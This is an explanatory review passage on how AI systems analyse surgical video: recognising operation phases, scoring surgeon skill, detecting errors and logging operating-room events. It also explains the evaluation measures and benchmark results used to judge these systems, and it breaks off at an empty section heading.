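# AI analysis of surgical video: how reliably it tracks operations, scores skill and detects errors

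## What do these systems watch, and what do they report?

AI analysis of surgical video uses software to interpret footage of operations. Different systems identify the stage an operation has reached, score the surgeon's skill, warn of an error or injury, or check that the surgeon has taken a safety step. Hospitals have had few direct ways to learn these things. Surgeons dictate a report after the operation, which Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*, call "a sanitized summary of events". Complications show up later and depend on the patient's health and aftercare as well as on the operation. Expert surgeons can watch and grade a recording, but it can run for hours and they have little time. Mascagni and colleagues want software to do much of this viewing; one of the four works for the surgical software firm Scialytics.

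### Where the video comes from

In open surgery, the surgeon cuts an opening wide enough to see and reach the organs directly, so the work doesn't require a camera. In keyhole surgery (called laparoscopy in the abdomen), the surgeon makes a few small cuts and inserts long, thin instruments and a camera on a rod. The whole team then works from the picture on a monitor. Robotic surgery uses similar small cuts, but the robot's arms move the instruments. The surgeon steers them throughout with a pair of controls at a console.

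Keyhole and robotic operations therefore produce video without extra equipment. The same is true of much of urology, where surgeons often reach the bladder or kidney through the body's own passages with a camera at the tip of the instrument. To film an open operation, someone has to mount a camera over the table and keep heads and hands out of its way. Buchanan, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support*, left open surgery out of their review because it lacked a continuous picture, and results from this field provide little evidence about it. They found 113 studies in general surgery published between 2015 and 2025. Of these, 89% concerned keyhole operations and 11% robotic ones, and 47 dealt only with keyhole removal of the gallbladder.

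Hospitals also may not record the video they show live during an operation. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, point out that many procedures are not routinely recorded. Patients may not be the main obstacle. In *The OR black box in urology*, Risch, Hügelmann and colleagues (2026) asked 316 patients at a German university hospital whether the hospital could store video of their operation, and 304 agreed. The patients' own surgeons handed out the questionnaire, which may have raised the figure, though the answers were anonymous.

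Some systems also record the operating room. The best known is the OR Black Box, which its makers modelled on the flight recorder. According to O'Sullivan (2026), in *What Really Makes Surgery Safer*, it captures video and sound from the room, the patient's vital signs and the heart rates of staff, who wear sensors. Room recordings can show who spoke to whom or how often a door opened, which the camera inside the body cannot. They take more effort to collect. For *Dynamic patterns of communication and workload during cardiac surgery*, researchers installed one camera over the incision, three wide-angle cameras and four separate voice recorders. *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency* (Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues, 2025) found 17 clinical studies of such recorders. All of them used the OR Black Box, and the product's founder co-authored 13.

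The remaining input is kinematics, the recorded positions and movements of the instruments. Surgical robots log these along with system events (*Advancing Genitourinary Cancer Surgery*). In ordinary keyhole surgery, software has to estimate the movements from the video.

### What the software gives back

Phase recognition labels each moment of the video with the stage of the operation it belongs to, such as "dissection" or "clipping and cutting", chosen from a list that developers fix beforehand. The labels help people find their way around a long recording. Other outputs also use them, since a movement that is harmless in one stage may be dangerous in another.

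An anatomical overlay marks structures on the picture, for example by outlining a ureter or a nerve, or colours the areas where cutting is safe or unsafe. A safety check judges whether the surgeon has met a stated standard. The most studied standard is the critical view of safety, the view of the anatomy a surgeon should obtain before cutting the duct and artery of the gallbladder. To obtain it, the surgeon must clear the surrounding tissue, free the lower gallbladder from the liver and leave only two structures running into the gallbladder.

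Event detection covers both errors and adverse events. An error is an action that departs from correct technique, whether or not it harms the patient. An adverse event is unintended harm, such as a cut ureter or unplanned bleeding. A surgeon who pulls too hard on the bowel has made an error even if nothing tears, and bleeding can start when nobody has done anything wrong. Mascagni and colleagues add near misses, in which the team narrowly avoids harm. Conventional records omit these.

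A skill score is a number or grade for how well a surgeon performed a task or operation. Software may learn to assign it directly from experts' ratings, or derive it from simpler measurements such as instrument movements and the time spent in each stage.

Researchers have studied some of these outputs far more than others. Of the 113 studies that Buchanan and colleagues reviewed, 56 identified anatomy (a group that includes the safety checks), 38 recognised phases, 18 tracked instruments, 17 detected actions or events, and 6 assessed skill. Some studies did more than one of these.

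### During the operation or afterwards

The same kind of model can run live or on a recording. Live software has only the frames up to the present moment and must produce results quickly enough for the surgical team to act on them. Software that analyzes a finished recording is under less time pressure and can use later events to interpret earlier ones. A model tested on whole recordings therefore needs a separate test for live use. A live prompt may prevent an injury, while a later report can only be used for teaching, documentation or assessment.

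Live tests in abdominal surgery go back at least to 2021, and other specialties have followed. In May 2026, surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London operated on a brain tumour with AI guidance, a case covered in TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation*. Buchanan and colleagues counted only 13 studies with live use, or 12%, each covering 1 to 51 operations. In five of the 13, the operating surgeon could not see the output. This arrangement, known as shadow mode, lets researchers check the software on real operations without the risk of a wrong answer misleading the surgeon, but it cannot show whether the software helps.

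### How developers train and test a model

The models are mostly neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable numbers. Surgeons, or people they supervise, first label a set of videos, marking for example when a stage starts or which structure is the cystic duct. During training, a computer passes the video through the network, compares the output with the label and calculates a penalty, called the "loss", that grows with the mismatch. It then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process over the whole set many times. In newer methods, the network first learns general features from unlabelled surgical video, so surgeons need to label less.

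A network with enough adjustable numbers can more or less memorise its training videos, so developers test it on videos held back from training. *Latest Advancements and Future Directions in Prostate Cancer Surgery* describes a typical case from 2024, in which Khanna and colleagues had 474 labelled videos of robotic prostate removal. They used 292 for training, 69 for checks during development and 113 for the test. The software's output on the test videos counts as right or wrong depending on whether it matches the labels people gave them, which are called the reference standard.

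This procedure can inflate the software's score. Neighboring frames of surgical video look much alike, so if a developer shuffles all the frames before dividing them, near-copies of the training images end up in the test, and the score partly measures memorization. To prevent this, all of a patient's video has to go in either the training set or the test set. Readers often cannot tell whether developers kept the test videos separate. Reinke and colleagues, some of whom work for equipment makers such as Intuitive and Medtronic, found this unclear in 37% of 46 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, the leading conference on medical image computing, and in 74% of 89 papers from the 2025 meeting.

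Test sets are also small, with a median of 22 videos in the 2023 papers. Those videos contain thousands of frames, but results for frames from the same patient are correlated, so each frame can't be counted as a separate piece of evidence. Reinke and colleagues recalculated the margin of uncertainty for software that recognises surgical actions, using 3,946 frames from 45 videos. When they accounted for which frames came from the same operation, the margin on the main measure became 13 times as wide.

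The software is scored against labels from trained raters, who often disagree about when one stage of an operation ends and the next begins. Scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much the raters differed, and 98% of the 2023 papers did not report this. If software matches one surgeon's labels more closely than a second surgeon does, it has probably learned some of the first surgeon's labeling habits as well as how to recognize the stages.

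Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source as its training data, while external validation tests the finished model on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026) warns that randomly splitting patients from one source into training and test sets is internal validation, even when a study calls it external. The distinction matters because a model can perform worse when new data differ from its training data, for example in the cameras or techniques used. This difference is called domain shift. Only 12% of the studies in the review by Buchanan and colleagues described external or multicentre validation.

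### Reading the numbers

In a hypothetical example, a program checks 1,000 one-minute clips for bleeding. A panel of surgeons has reviewed the same clips and found bleeding in 50.

| | Surgeons found bleeding | Surgeons found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged bleeding | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Software raised no flag | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 60 clips in the upper row are false alarms, and the 10 below the 40 are misses. The table gives the counts needed to calculate four standard measures, as defined in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021).

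| Measure | What it gives | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (or recall) | Share of bleeding clips that the software flagged | 40/50 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of clips without bleeding that it left alone | 890/950 = 94% |
| Positive predictive value (or precision) | Share of flags that were right | 40/100 = 40% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged clips that really had no bleeding | 890/900 = 99% |

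A surgeon who hears an alarm cares most about the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. In this example, six alarms in ten are false despite a specificity of 94%. Monaghan and colleagues explain that sensitivity and specificity stay fairly stable for a given test, whereas predictive values change with how common the condition is. The share of false alarms therefore rises as bleeding becomes rarer.

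F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80) = 0.53. It does not count the 890 clips that the software correctly did not flag. For phase recognition, researchers usually calculate F1 for each phase and average the results.

The most obvious measure is accuracy, the share of clips on which the software and the surgeons agree. Here that is (40 + 890)/1,000, or 93%. A program that never flags anything would be useless, yet it would have a higher accuracy of 95%, because it would agree with the surgeons on all 950 clips without bleeding. Buchanan and colleagues describe the same problem with a model that grades how difficult a gallbladder operation will be. If it is trained mostly on mild cases, it can reach high accuracy by nearly always predicting "mild" while missing the gangrenous gallbladders. Accuracy was nonetheless the measure that phase-recognition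 studies reported most often, in 29 of 38.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The software flagged 10% of the clips and the surgeons 5%. If both had answered at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "bleeding" in 0.5% of clips and on "no bleeding" in 85.5%, for a total of 86%. They actually agreed on 93%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance, which here is (0.93 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86) = 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the program that never flags anything.

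Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared pairs of raters who each judged 100 cases. When "yes" and "no" were about equally common, 85% agreement gave a kappa of 0.70. When "yes" was much more common, the same 85% gave 0.32. In a third example, the raters agreed on 90 cases, all of them "yes", and kappa was slightly below zero. Shankar and Bangdiwala consider this a defect and prefer another statistic. A low kappa can therefore come from a lopsided sample as well as from poor judgement, and only the full table shows which.

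All the figures so far assume that the software answers yes or no, but most models produce a score, and developers choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more bleeding but raises more false alarms. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the event than to a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect ranking.

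A model can rank cases well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Calibration is the match between predicted and observed frequencies. Of the clips to which the software gives a 30% chance of bleeding, about 30% should show bleeding. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its AUROC was 0.81, but it overestimated the risk for patients whose predicted risk exceeded 20%. Calibration matters at least as much as ranking when software shows a surgeon a percentage.

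Overlays need a different measure, one that shows how closely the software's outline matches the surgeons' outline. The Dice coefficient is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. An average Dice coefficient can hide poor results in difficult frames. When Reinke and colleagues re-examined seven programs that outline instruments, the median coefficient fell by 0.34 in frames where instruments crossed.

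## How well can software follow the course of an operation?

The best published software correctly identifies the current stage of a gallbladder removal in about 95% of frames, using only the video recorded up to that point. Scores are lower for several other operations, and general-purpose AI models with no surgical training do far worse. Other systems film the whole operating room and log events such as the patient's arrival.

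### From single frames to stages

Phase recognition begins with single frames, usually one per second of video. A neural network called an encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, or "features", that reflect what is visible, such as instruments and tissue. One frame often isn't enough to identify the phase, because the same grasper can hold the same gallbladder in several phases, and smoke or blood can hide everything for a while. A second network, the temporal model, therefore combines the features of many frames. The software then converts the result into a probability for each phase on the developers' list and outputs the most probable one.

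A live system has to follow an operation using only past frames, which researchers call the "online" or "causal" setting, and it has to keep up with the video for an hour or more. If it reprocesses the whole operation so far at every new frame, the computation per frame keeps growing.

### Frame accuracy and the Jaccard index

The simplest score is the share of frames labelled correctly, which can be high even when a model misses an entire phase. If an operation lasts 60 minutes and one phase lasts 2, a model that never recognises that phase but labels everything else correctly is still right for 58 of the 60 minutes, or 96.7% of frames.

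The failure shows up in the Jaccard index. For each phase, this index divides the number of frames that both the software and the surgeon assigned to that phase by the number that either of them assigned to it. The missed phase scores 0. If the software added those two minutes to a neighbouring phase of 20 minutes, that phase scores 20/22, or 0.91. If the operation has five other phases, all labelled perfectly, the average over the seven is 0.84.

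Frame accuracy is least sensitive to mistakes in short phases, even though these phases can matter most. Oh and Sun (2026), in *SurgicalMamba*, note that dissection in a gallbladder operation takes minutes, while clipping can be over in seconds. The surgeon divides the duct and artery during clipping and cutting, so a wrong cut at this stage could do the most harm.

Scores also depend on how strictly researchers treat the boundaries between phases. Under the "relaxed" rule, a model is not penalized for marking a phase change up to 10 seconds early or late. This is reasonable because surgeons also disagree about the exact moment, but it raises scores. SurgicalMamba, for example, has a Jaccard index of 88.5% under the relaxed rule and 82.7% under the strict one.

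### Ten years on the same 80 videos

Researchers have measured most of the field's progress using Cholec80, a public set of 80 videos of keyhole gallbladder removal from the University of Strasbourg. Each frame is labelled with one of seven phases of the operation. The Strasbourg group introduced the dataset in 2016 along with EndoNet, an early deep network for recognising these phases. EndoNet analysed each frame separately, and a statistical model then smoothed the results using the order in which phases tend to occur.

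TeCNO (2020) replaced that model with temporal convolutions, which are learned filters that slide along the sequence of features. Several layers of them can cover many minutes of video. Later systems, including Trans-SVNet (2021), used transformers, which compare the current frame directly with earlier ones and give more weight to those that seem relevant. This works well, but the number of comparisons grows with the length of the operation unless developers limit how many earlier frames the model uses.

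State-space models avoid this by updating a fixed-size memory at every frame. Oh and Sun collected the scores of earlier systems from the original papers. The table shows some of these scores, all under the relaxed rule.

| Model | Year | How it handles time | Accuracy | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoNet | 2016 | Statistical model of phase order | 81.7% | Not reported |
| TeCNO | 2020 | Temporal convolutions | 88.6% | 75.1% |
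| Trans-SVNet | 2021 | Transformer | 90.3% | 79.3% |
| Surgformer | 2024 | Transformer | 93.4% | 84.1% |
| DACAT | 2025 | Retrieval of a related earlier clip | 95.5% | 87.4% |
| SurgicalMamba | 2026 | State-space model | 96.1% | 88.5% |

In simplified form, a state-space model computes its new memory as

h(n) = a(n) × h(n−1) + b(n) × x(n)

Here x(n) holds the features of frame n, and h is the memory. The factor a(n), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory is kept, and b(n) sets where in the memory the new frame goes. Each update takes the same amount of computation, however long the operation has been running.

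Oh and Sun changed two things about this scheme, starting with how fast the model's memory fades. A small extra network, trained on the labelled phase boundaries, estimates from the image whether the operation is moving from one phase to another. Its output λ runs from 0 to 1, and the survival factor becomes a(n) raised to the power 1 + λ. If 90% of the memory normally survives a frame, only 81% survives when λ is 1. After ten such frames, 12% of the old memory is left, compared with 35% at the normal rate.

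The second change deals with instruments and views that recur during an operation. A plain state-space model stores similar frames in the same part of its memory, where they become hard to tell apart. SurgicalMamba rotates the stored memory at intervals, by an amount that depends on what has just happened. A clipping scene after a long dissection is therefore stored in a different place from a similar scene before the dissection.

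Oh and Sun measured each part's contribution by removing it and retesting the system under the strict rule. Removing the rotation lowered the Jaccard index by 2.0 percentage points, and removing the variable forgetting lowered it by 1.6. A plain state-space model reached 77.7%, five points below the full system. These gains look real but modest. SurgicalMamba's lead over DACAT is less certain. Its average relaxed Jaccard index is 1.1 points higher, but its scores varied between the 40 test videos with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, which gives the average a standard error of about 1.3. Only a video-by-video comparison of the two models could show whether the lead is more than chance.

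Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. The model processed 88 frames a second on a single graphics processor, or 313 after a standard optimisation, which is faster than the 25 to 60 that surgical cameras typically produce.

### How far the 95% carries

*How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists how 11 public datasets were labelled. One senior surgeon labelled Cholec80, so it's unknown how often a second surgeon would have agreed, and unclear how much room for improvement is left. For HeiCo, a set of colorectal operations, different raters agreed on the phases with a kappa of 0.68 to 0.79, and even repeat labelling by the same rater reached only 0.83.

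Results also vary with the operation. On AutoLaparo, a set of 21 videos of keyhole womb removal, SurgicalMamba scored 89.5% for accuracy but only 68.9% on the Jaccard index, both under the strict rule. For specialised models on other operations, the best accuracies Zhang and colleagues found were 96.5% for cataract surgery, 86.5% for pituitary surgery, 73% for gastric bypass (by a model called ZEN, on the MultiBypass140 videos) and 64% for colorectal surgery (on the HeiCo videos). The test rules differed, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between cataract and colorectal surgery is large. Human raters also had trouble agreeing on colorectal surgery. Results from gallbladder removal are therefore a poor guide to what a hospital should expect for other operations.

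### General-purpose models without surgical training

All of these systems learned from labelled surgical video, which is scarce and expensive. A general-purpose model that could already interpret an operation would remove much of that cost. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with SurgKnowBench, a benchmark published in November 2026. It combines 11 datasets into 376,602 test items covering seven kinds of operation and seven tasks.

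They tested 17 models that accept both images and text. Two were small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025. Twelve were open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Gemma and Pixtral families, with 7 to 78 billion parameters. The other three, HuatuoGPT-Vision, Lingshu and MedGemma, were trained on medical data. The tests did not include the most capable models of late 2026, as Maier (2026) also points out in *How to Train a Surgeon?*, so the results describe small and mid-sized models and don't show what the strongest ones could do.

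The table compares the best model on each task with two baselines, answering at random and always giving the most common answer. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare instruments count as much as common ones.

| Task | Measure | Best model | Random | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the instruments in view | Macro-F1 | 26.1% | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| Locate an instrument | F1 | 22.7% | 0% | 0% |
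| Name instrument, action and tissue together | Macro-F1 | 4.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Name the current action | Macro-F1 | 27.1% | 13.5% | 17.6% |
| Name the phase | Accuracy | 24.8% | 10.2% | 29.9% |
| Grade the critical view of safety | Kappa | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rate surgical skill | Kappa | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 |

In identifying the phase of an operation, no general-purpose model had a higher average score across seven datasets than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The best model on each dataset beat the baseline on five of the seven, usually by less than five points, and which model was best varied by dataset. On Cholec80, GPT-4o-mini scored 40.1% against a baseline of 37.4%. The best specialised model that Zhang and colleagues list for the same videos scored 92.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the general-purpose models received a single frame, which might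 not be enough for a surgeon either, while the specialised models could also use the preceding minutes of video.

That explanation is weaker for the critical view of safety, where the models could receive several images from the relevant stretch of video. They had to grade three criteria from 0 to 2 in each of 96 cases. Three models reached 71.2% accuracy, the same as always giving the most common grade, and their kappa was zero. GPT-4o-mini and Lingshu made more dangerous errors. They often marked criteria as met when the human raters had given low grades, which could lead a surgeon who relied on them to cut without a safe view. Their accuracies of 15.6% and 9.4% were well below the 32.8% from random answers.

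To assess skill, the models rated gallbladder videos in the HeiChole dataset from 1 to 5 on five items, including tissue handling and efficiency. Most of the human ratings are near the middle of the scale, so always giving the most common rating was off by only 0.63 points on average. No model had a smaller average error. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest kappa, 0.14, with an average error of 0.81. Neither medical training nor larger size consistently helped on either of these judgement tasks.

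#### What access to a library changed

Surgical trainees learn by reading as well as watching, so Zhang and colleagues next gave 16 of the models two tools. One outlined separate regions in the picture, and the other searched a library of 74,315 items drawn from textbooks, clinical guidelines, narrated tutorial videos and annotated cases. This stage used 952 test items, chosen largely because a panel of the open models had done badly on them.

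Scores for naming instruments rose in 15 of the 16 models, but this overstates the benefit of the tools. When researchers pick items that models got wrong, almost any change of instructions will correct some of the answers. A second comparison, on five models, kept the instructions essentially the same and switched only the tools on or off. All five improved at naming actions (by 4.6 to 26.2 points), instruments (1.4 to 9.7) and phases (0.3 to 3.7). On the critical view and on skill, some models improved and others got worse.

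Even the larger gains started from very low scores. With the tools, the best score for naming actions was 27.6%, below the 30.0% for always giving the most common answer. This test also included all 96 critical-view cases, and the best kappa was 0.08 both with and without the tools.

Models often failed to connect what they retrieved with what was in the picture. This was a bigger problem than the search tool, since 57% to 82% of the tool's top results were relevant to the query. In some critical-view cases, guideline text led a model to abandon a correct judgement. When GPT-4o-mini had access to the tools, its recall for the most common action, "hold", dropped from 76% to 7%. For models of this kind, access to a library of surgical knowledge does not replace training on labelled surgical video.

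### Timing events across the room

The surgical camera misses much of an operation, including the patient's arrival, the anaesthetic and the cleaning afterwards. Nurses usually log when these events happen by hand while doing other work. *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, a study at a Wisconsin children's hospital, followed six such events: the patient entering the room, the check before the procedure, the final "timeout" check, the first incision, the closing of the wound and the patient leaving.

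Cameras on the wall can now produce such records automatically. *Implementation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Is Associated with Increased Case Volume* describes a system in 15 heart and chest operating rooms at Houston Methodist hospital. One network finds the patient, staff and equipment in each picture, and a transformer uses their positions over time to identify which event is taking place. The system also logs moments that staff had not recorded before, such as when they finish covering the patient with sterile drapes. Logging that moment separates two stages of preparation that the old records had merged.

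The best evidence on accuracy comes from Stanford Health Care, which ran a system in 15 operating rooms for eight months. *Computer Vision Fixes Operating Room Clock Delays* (Yesil, 2026) reports that across seven surgical specialties, the software's times were as accurate as those of people who reviewed the video without seeing its output. Nurses' entries were five to six minutes late, and the delay grew during long transplant operations and late-night shifts. Aimbient makes the software (Pennic, 2026, *Aimbient AI Automates OR Documentation Across Specialties With Human-Level Accuracy*). Stanford is a single academic centre, so the result still needs to be repeated elsewhere. Even so, the task is much easier than recognising the phases of an operation from video inside the body, because a patient entering a room looks much the same whatever the operation.

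A person may still do the timing when a study uses an "AI-enabled" product. In *Optimizing operating room efficiency in robotic‐assisted total knee arthroplasty*, researchers used a camera product sold under that label, but an experienced engineer captured the 75 timestamps for each operation.

Whether better timing improves anything is less clear. Houston Methodist performed more operations when it used its system, but other changes at the hospital could also explain the increase. Hospitals can also use the same records to compare staff. Loo, Mcglennen and colleagues did this for knee replacements between 2022 and 2025 in *Measuring provider-level differences in perioperative workflow using computer vision-based artificial intelligence*. Staff have noticed that they could be compared. *3 Ways AI Is Rewriting the Rules of OR Efficiency*, from the US association of operating-room nurses (AORN),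 describes a Florida hospital where managers held open meetings before the cameras were installed and promised that nobody would use the recordings to punish mistakes.

### Time with the camera outside the body

In keyhole surgery the team sometimes takes the camera out, for example to wipe the lens, change the viewing angle or pass a hernia mesh through the same opening. While it is out, nobody can see inside the patient. Software can detect these gaps because the video no longer shows any anatomy.

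*AI-powered monitoring of out-of-body idle time in laparoscopic general surgery* (Dayan, Nizri and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the camera was outside the patient's body in 5,041 operations at a Tel Aviv hospital, using software from the company Theator. Three of the four authors had earlier published with Tamir Wolf, a co-founder of Theator. The camera was outside for more than 5% of the operating time in half of the operations, and for more than 10% in a fifth. The average ranged from 2.9% in weight-loss surgery to 10.1% in repairs of ventral hernias, which occur in the front wall of the abdomen. Many of the hernia teams had to insert a mesh, so the higher figure doesn't show that they were inefficient. The software gives only a total for each operation, so it can't separate necessary time outside the body from avoidable time.

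Operations with more of this time also lasted longer, by 28% for every extra five minutes. Part of that increase arises because the gaps count towards the length of the operation. A typical appendix removal took 29 minutes, so five more minutes would lengthen it by 17%, but the measured difference was 70%. Difficulty probably explains much of the rest, since a hard operation takes longer and may dirty the lens more often. Dayan and colleagues accept that the gaps may be a result of difficulty rather than a cause of delay.

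They also found that each additional 5 percentage points of outside time was associated with 9% higher odds of an adverse event, though not of bleeding. Theator's software both measured outside time and labelled the events, so the association is between two outputs of one system. No surgeon rechecked the event labels for this study.

The cost estimate needs even more care. Dayan and colleagues valued the time at $758,829 over five years, assuming $36 a minute, and they stress that a hospital could not simply recover this money. The total roughly fits their measurements, but the breakdown doesn't. For the 305 weight-loss operations, the time averaged 3.04 minutes each, which comes to about $33,000, but the paper gives $118,201.

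### The OR Black Box

The OR Black Box collects more data than any of these systems, but in the published work on teams, researchers do most of the interpretation by reviewing its synchronised recordings themselves. O'Sullivan describes one such project, in which Patricia Trbovich of the University of Toronto and colleagues are reviewing 195 operations from hospitals in Toronto and Palo Alto, California. The project provides evidence about operating rooms but doesn't test how well AI can analyse them.

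Trbovich mainly concludes that poor results often start with how hospitals set up the work, including equipment placement, room layout and team communication. Trbovich attributes most of the errors to "a lack of design" rather than a lack of skill, and reports seeing staff adapt to surprises far more often than make mistakes. If that is right, software that analyzes only footage of the surgeon's instruments will miss many of the causes of error. But the evidence is still thin. O'Sullivan works in communications at Trbovich's school, and the article gives no figures for how often each cause occurred or how closely the reviewers agreed.

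## How closely do automated skill scores agree with expert surgeons?

In the strongest published results, automated skill scores correlate with experts' ratings at about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. These results come from simulators and keyhole bowel surgery. For other operations the agreement is lower or unknown, and many studies show only that software can distinguish beginners from experienced surgeons, which is much easier than matching experts' ratings.

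### The scales surgeons use

The Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS) works for any kind of surgery. *Technical skill assessment in minimally invasive surgery using artificial intelligence* (Pedrett, Mascagni and colleagues, 2023) lists its seven items: respect for tissue, time and motion, instrument handling, knowledge of instruments, use of assistants, flow of the operation and forward planning, and knowledge of the specific procedure. A rater scores each from 1 to 5, so the highest total is 35.

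The Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills (GOALS) covers keyhole surgery, and the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS) adapts it for robotic surgery. Both use the same 1-to-5 ratings.

| Item | What the rater judges | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Depth perception | Whether instruments go straight to their target or overshoot | Both |
| Bimanual dexterity | Whether the two hands work together | Both |
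| Efficiency | Whether the work progresses without wasted movement | Both |
| Autonomy | How much help the surgeon needs | Both |
| Tissue handling | Whether the surgeon grips and pulls tissue gently | GOALS |
| Force sensitivity | The same, for a surgeon who must judge force largely by eye | GEARS |
| Robotic control | How well the surgeon positions the camera and the robot's arms | GEARS |

A score based only on video from inside the body covers less than the scale it is named after, because the camera can't capture everything the scale rates. *Comparative Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Surgical Workflow and Skill Analysis* (Wagner, Müller-Stich and colleagues, 2021) dropped autonomy from GOALS because the video didn't show what people said or how much a senior surgeon helped. *SurgSkill-Bench* (2026), a collection of expert-scored videos for testing software, leaves out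 the OSATS items on assistants and on knowledge of the procedure.

### How well the raters agree

Researchers describe agreement between raters with a reliability figure, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between performances and not from the raters. Averaging several raters improves it. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

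If the reliability of a single rater's scores (r) is 0.6, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.82. A paper that reports only the figure for the average can make individual raters look more consistent than they are.

Rater reliability also limits how accurate any software can appear. Even a program that measured true skill perfectly would correlate at only √0.6, or 0.77, with a single rater of reliability 0.6, because of the rater's own errors. Against the average of three such raters, the limit is 0.90.

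Opinions differ on how reliable the human scales are. Pedrett and colleagues consider the reliability of OSATS and GEARS proven. But Mainwaring, Guidozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, reviewed 41 studies of human-scored tools for gallbladder removal, including nine of GOALS and seven of OSATS, and found that reliability varied. Some studies only described how well raters agreed, and many did not say whether the raters had training. For operations inside the ureter and kidney, *RAUL* (2026) reports that earlier work found that people reviewing video could not reliably tell experts from others, and that scores from crowds of paid raters matched experts' scores poorly.

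### Scores built from instrument movements

One way to automate scoring is to track the tips of the instruments and calculate how they move. The simplest measure is path length, the total distance a tip travels:

L = Σ |p(i+1) − p(i)|

Here p(i) is the position of the tip in frame i. For the same task, a skilled surgeon usually needs a shorter path.

Smoothness measures start from jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. With a time Δt between frames, software can estimate it from four successive positions:

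j(i) = [p(i+3) − 3p(i+2) + 3p(i+1) − p(i)] / Δt³

The squared jerk, summed over the whole movement, increases with hesitation and correction. It also depends on the movement's duration (T) and the distance the instrument travelled (L), so researchers often multiply it by T⁵/L² to get a value without units. A lower value means a smoother movement.

Jerk is very sensitive to tracking errors. At 25 frames a second, an error of 1 millimetre in a single position can add a false jerk of about 47,000 mm/s³, while the jerk of a perfectly smooth 5-centimetre movement lasting one second peaks at 3,000 mm/s³. Developers therefore have to smooth the track before they calculate anything, and the amount of smoothing they choose affects how smooth the surgeon appears.

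A surgical robot records positions in three dimensions, but the picture from an ordinary keyhole camera is flat. If a tip moves sideways by a distance D while it is Z away from the lens, it moves across the picture by roughly

d = f × D / Z

where f is a constant of the camera. Moving an instrument by 2 centimetres therefore produces twice as long a path on screen at a distance of 5 centimetres as it does at 10. A surgeon whose assistant holds the camera close will seem to waste movement. Movement straight towards the lens hardly registers, and when the camera itself moves, a resting instrument seems to travel.

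Software can try to recover the missing depth. In *Monocular 3D Tooltip Tracking in Robotic Surgery*, Kostic (2025) used one network to find the instrument tips and another to estimate their relative depth, then converted the results to real-world coordinates. The method scored 84.5 out of 100 for three-dimensional tracking without task-specific training and 91.2 with it. The test used recordings of suturing on a training model, where no blood or smoke obscured the instruments.

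Researchers have tested motion measures on few real gallbladder operations. Mainwaring and colleagues found six studies, with 6 to 47 operations each. Some used magnetic or optical sensors, while others tracked the instrument tip in 2D video, in one case by marking it by hand. They rated the methods of all six studies as doubtful or inadequate. In gynaecology, *Real-time automatic detection of gynecological laparoscopic surgical instruments* describes a tracker built from 265 videos from two Chinese hospitals and proposes several motion measures as a numerical counterpart to GOALS.

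Trainees can understand motion measures, but these measures cover only part of surgical skill. A surgeon who made short, smooth movements would score well on them even after clipping the wrong duct.

### Scores learned directly from video

The alternative is to train a neural network on videos that experts have scored, so that it learns which features predict the scores. A typical system cuts the video into segments and runs each through a network that processes several frames at once, which lets it detect movement as well as appearance. A final layer combines the segments into a score. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* (2026) found convolutional networks, the standard type for images, in about 60% of the studies it covered, though some of these networks only located instruments or tissue.

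The network doesn't need a formula for skill, but it can also learn things that merely accompany high scores, such as an easy patient or a better camera. Its scores come without an explanation unless developers add a way to produce one. Each scored operation also provides very little to learn from, because an hour of video may come with only five numbers.

Developers have also reused phase recognition to score skill. Mascagni and colleagues explain that the time spent in each phase and the order of steps correlate with proficiency. Such a score is easy to compute, but a difficult gallbladder also lengthens the dissection, so a slow operation may not reflect low skill.

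### How close the scores come

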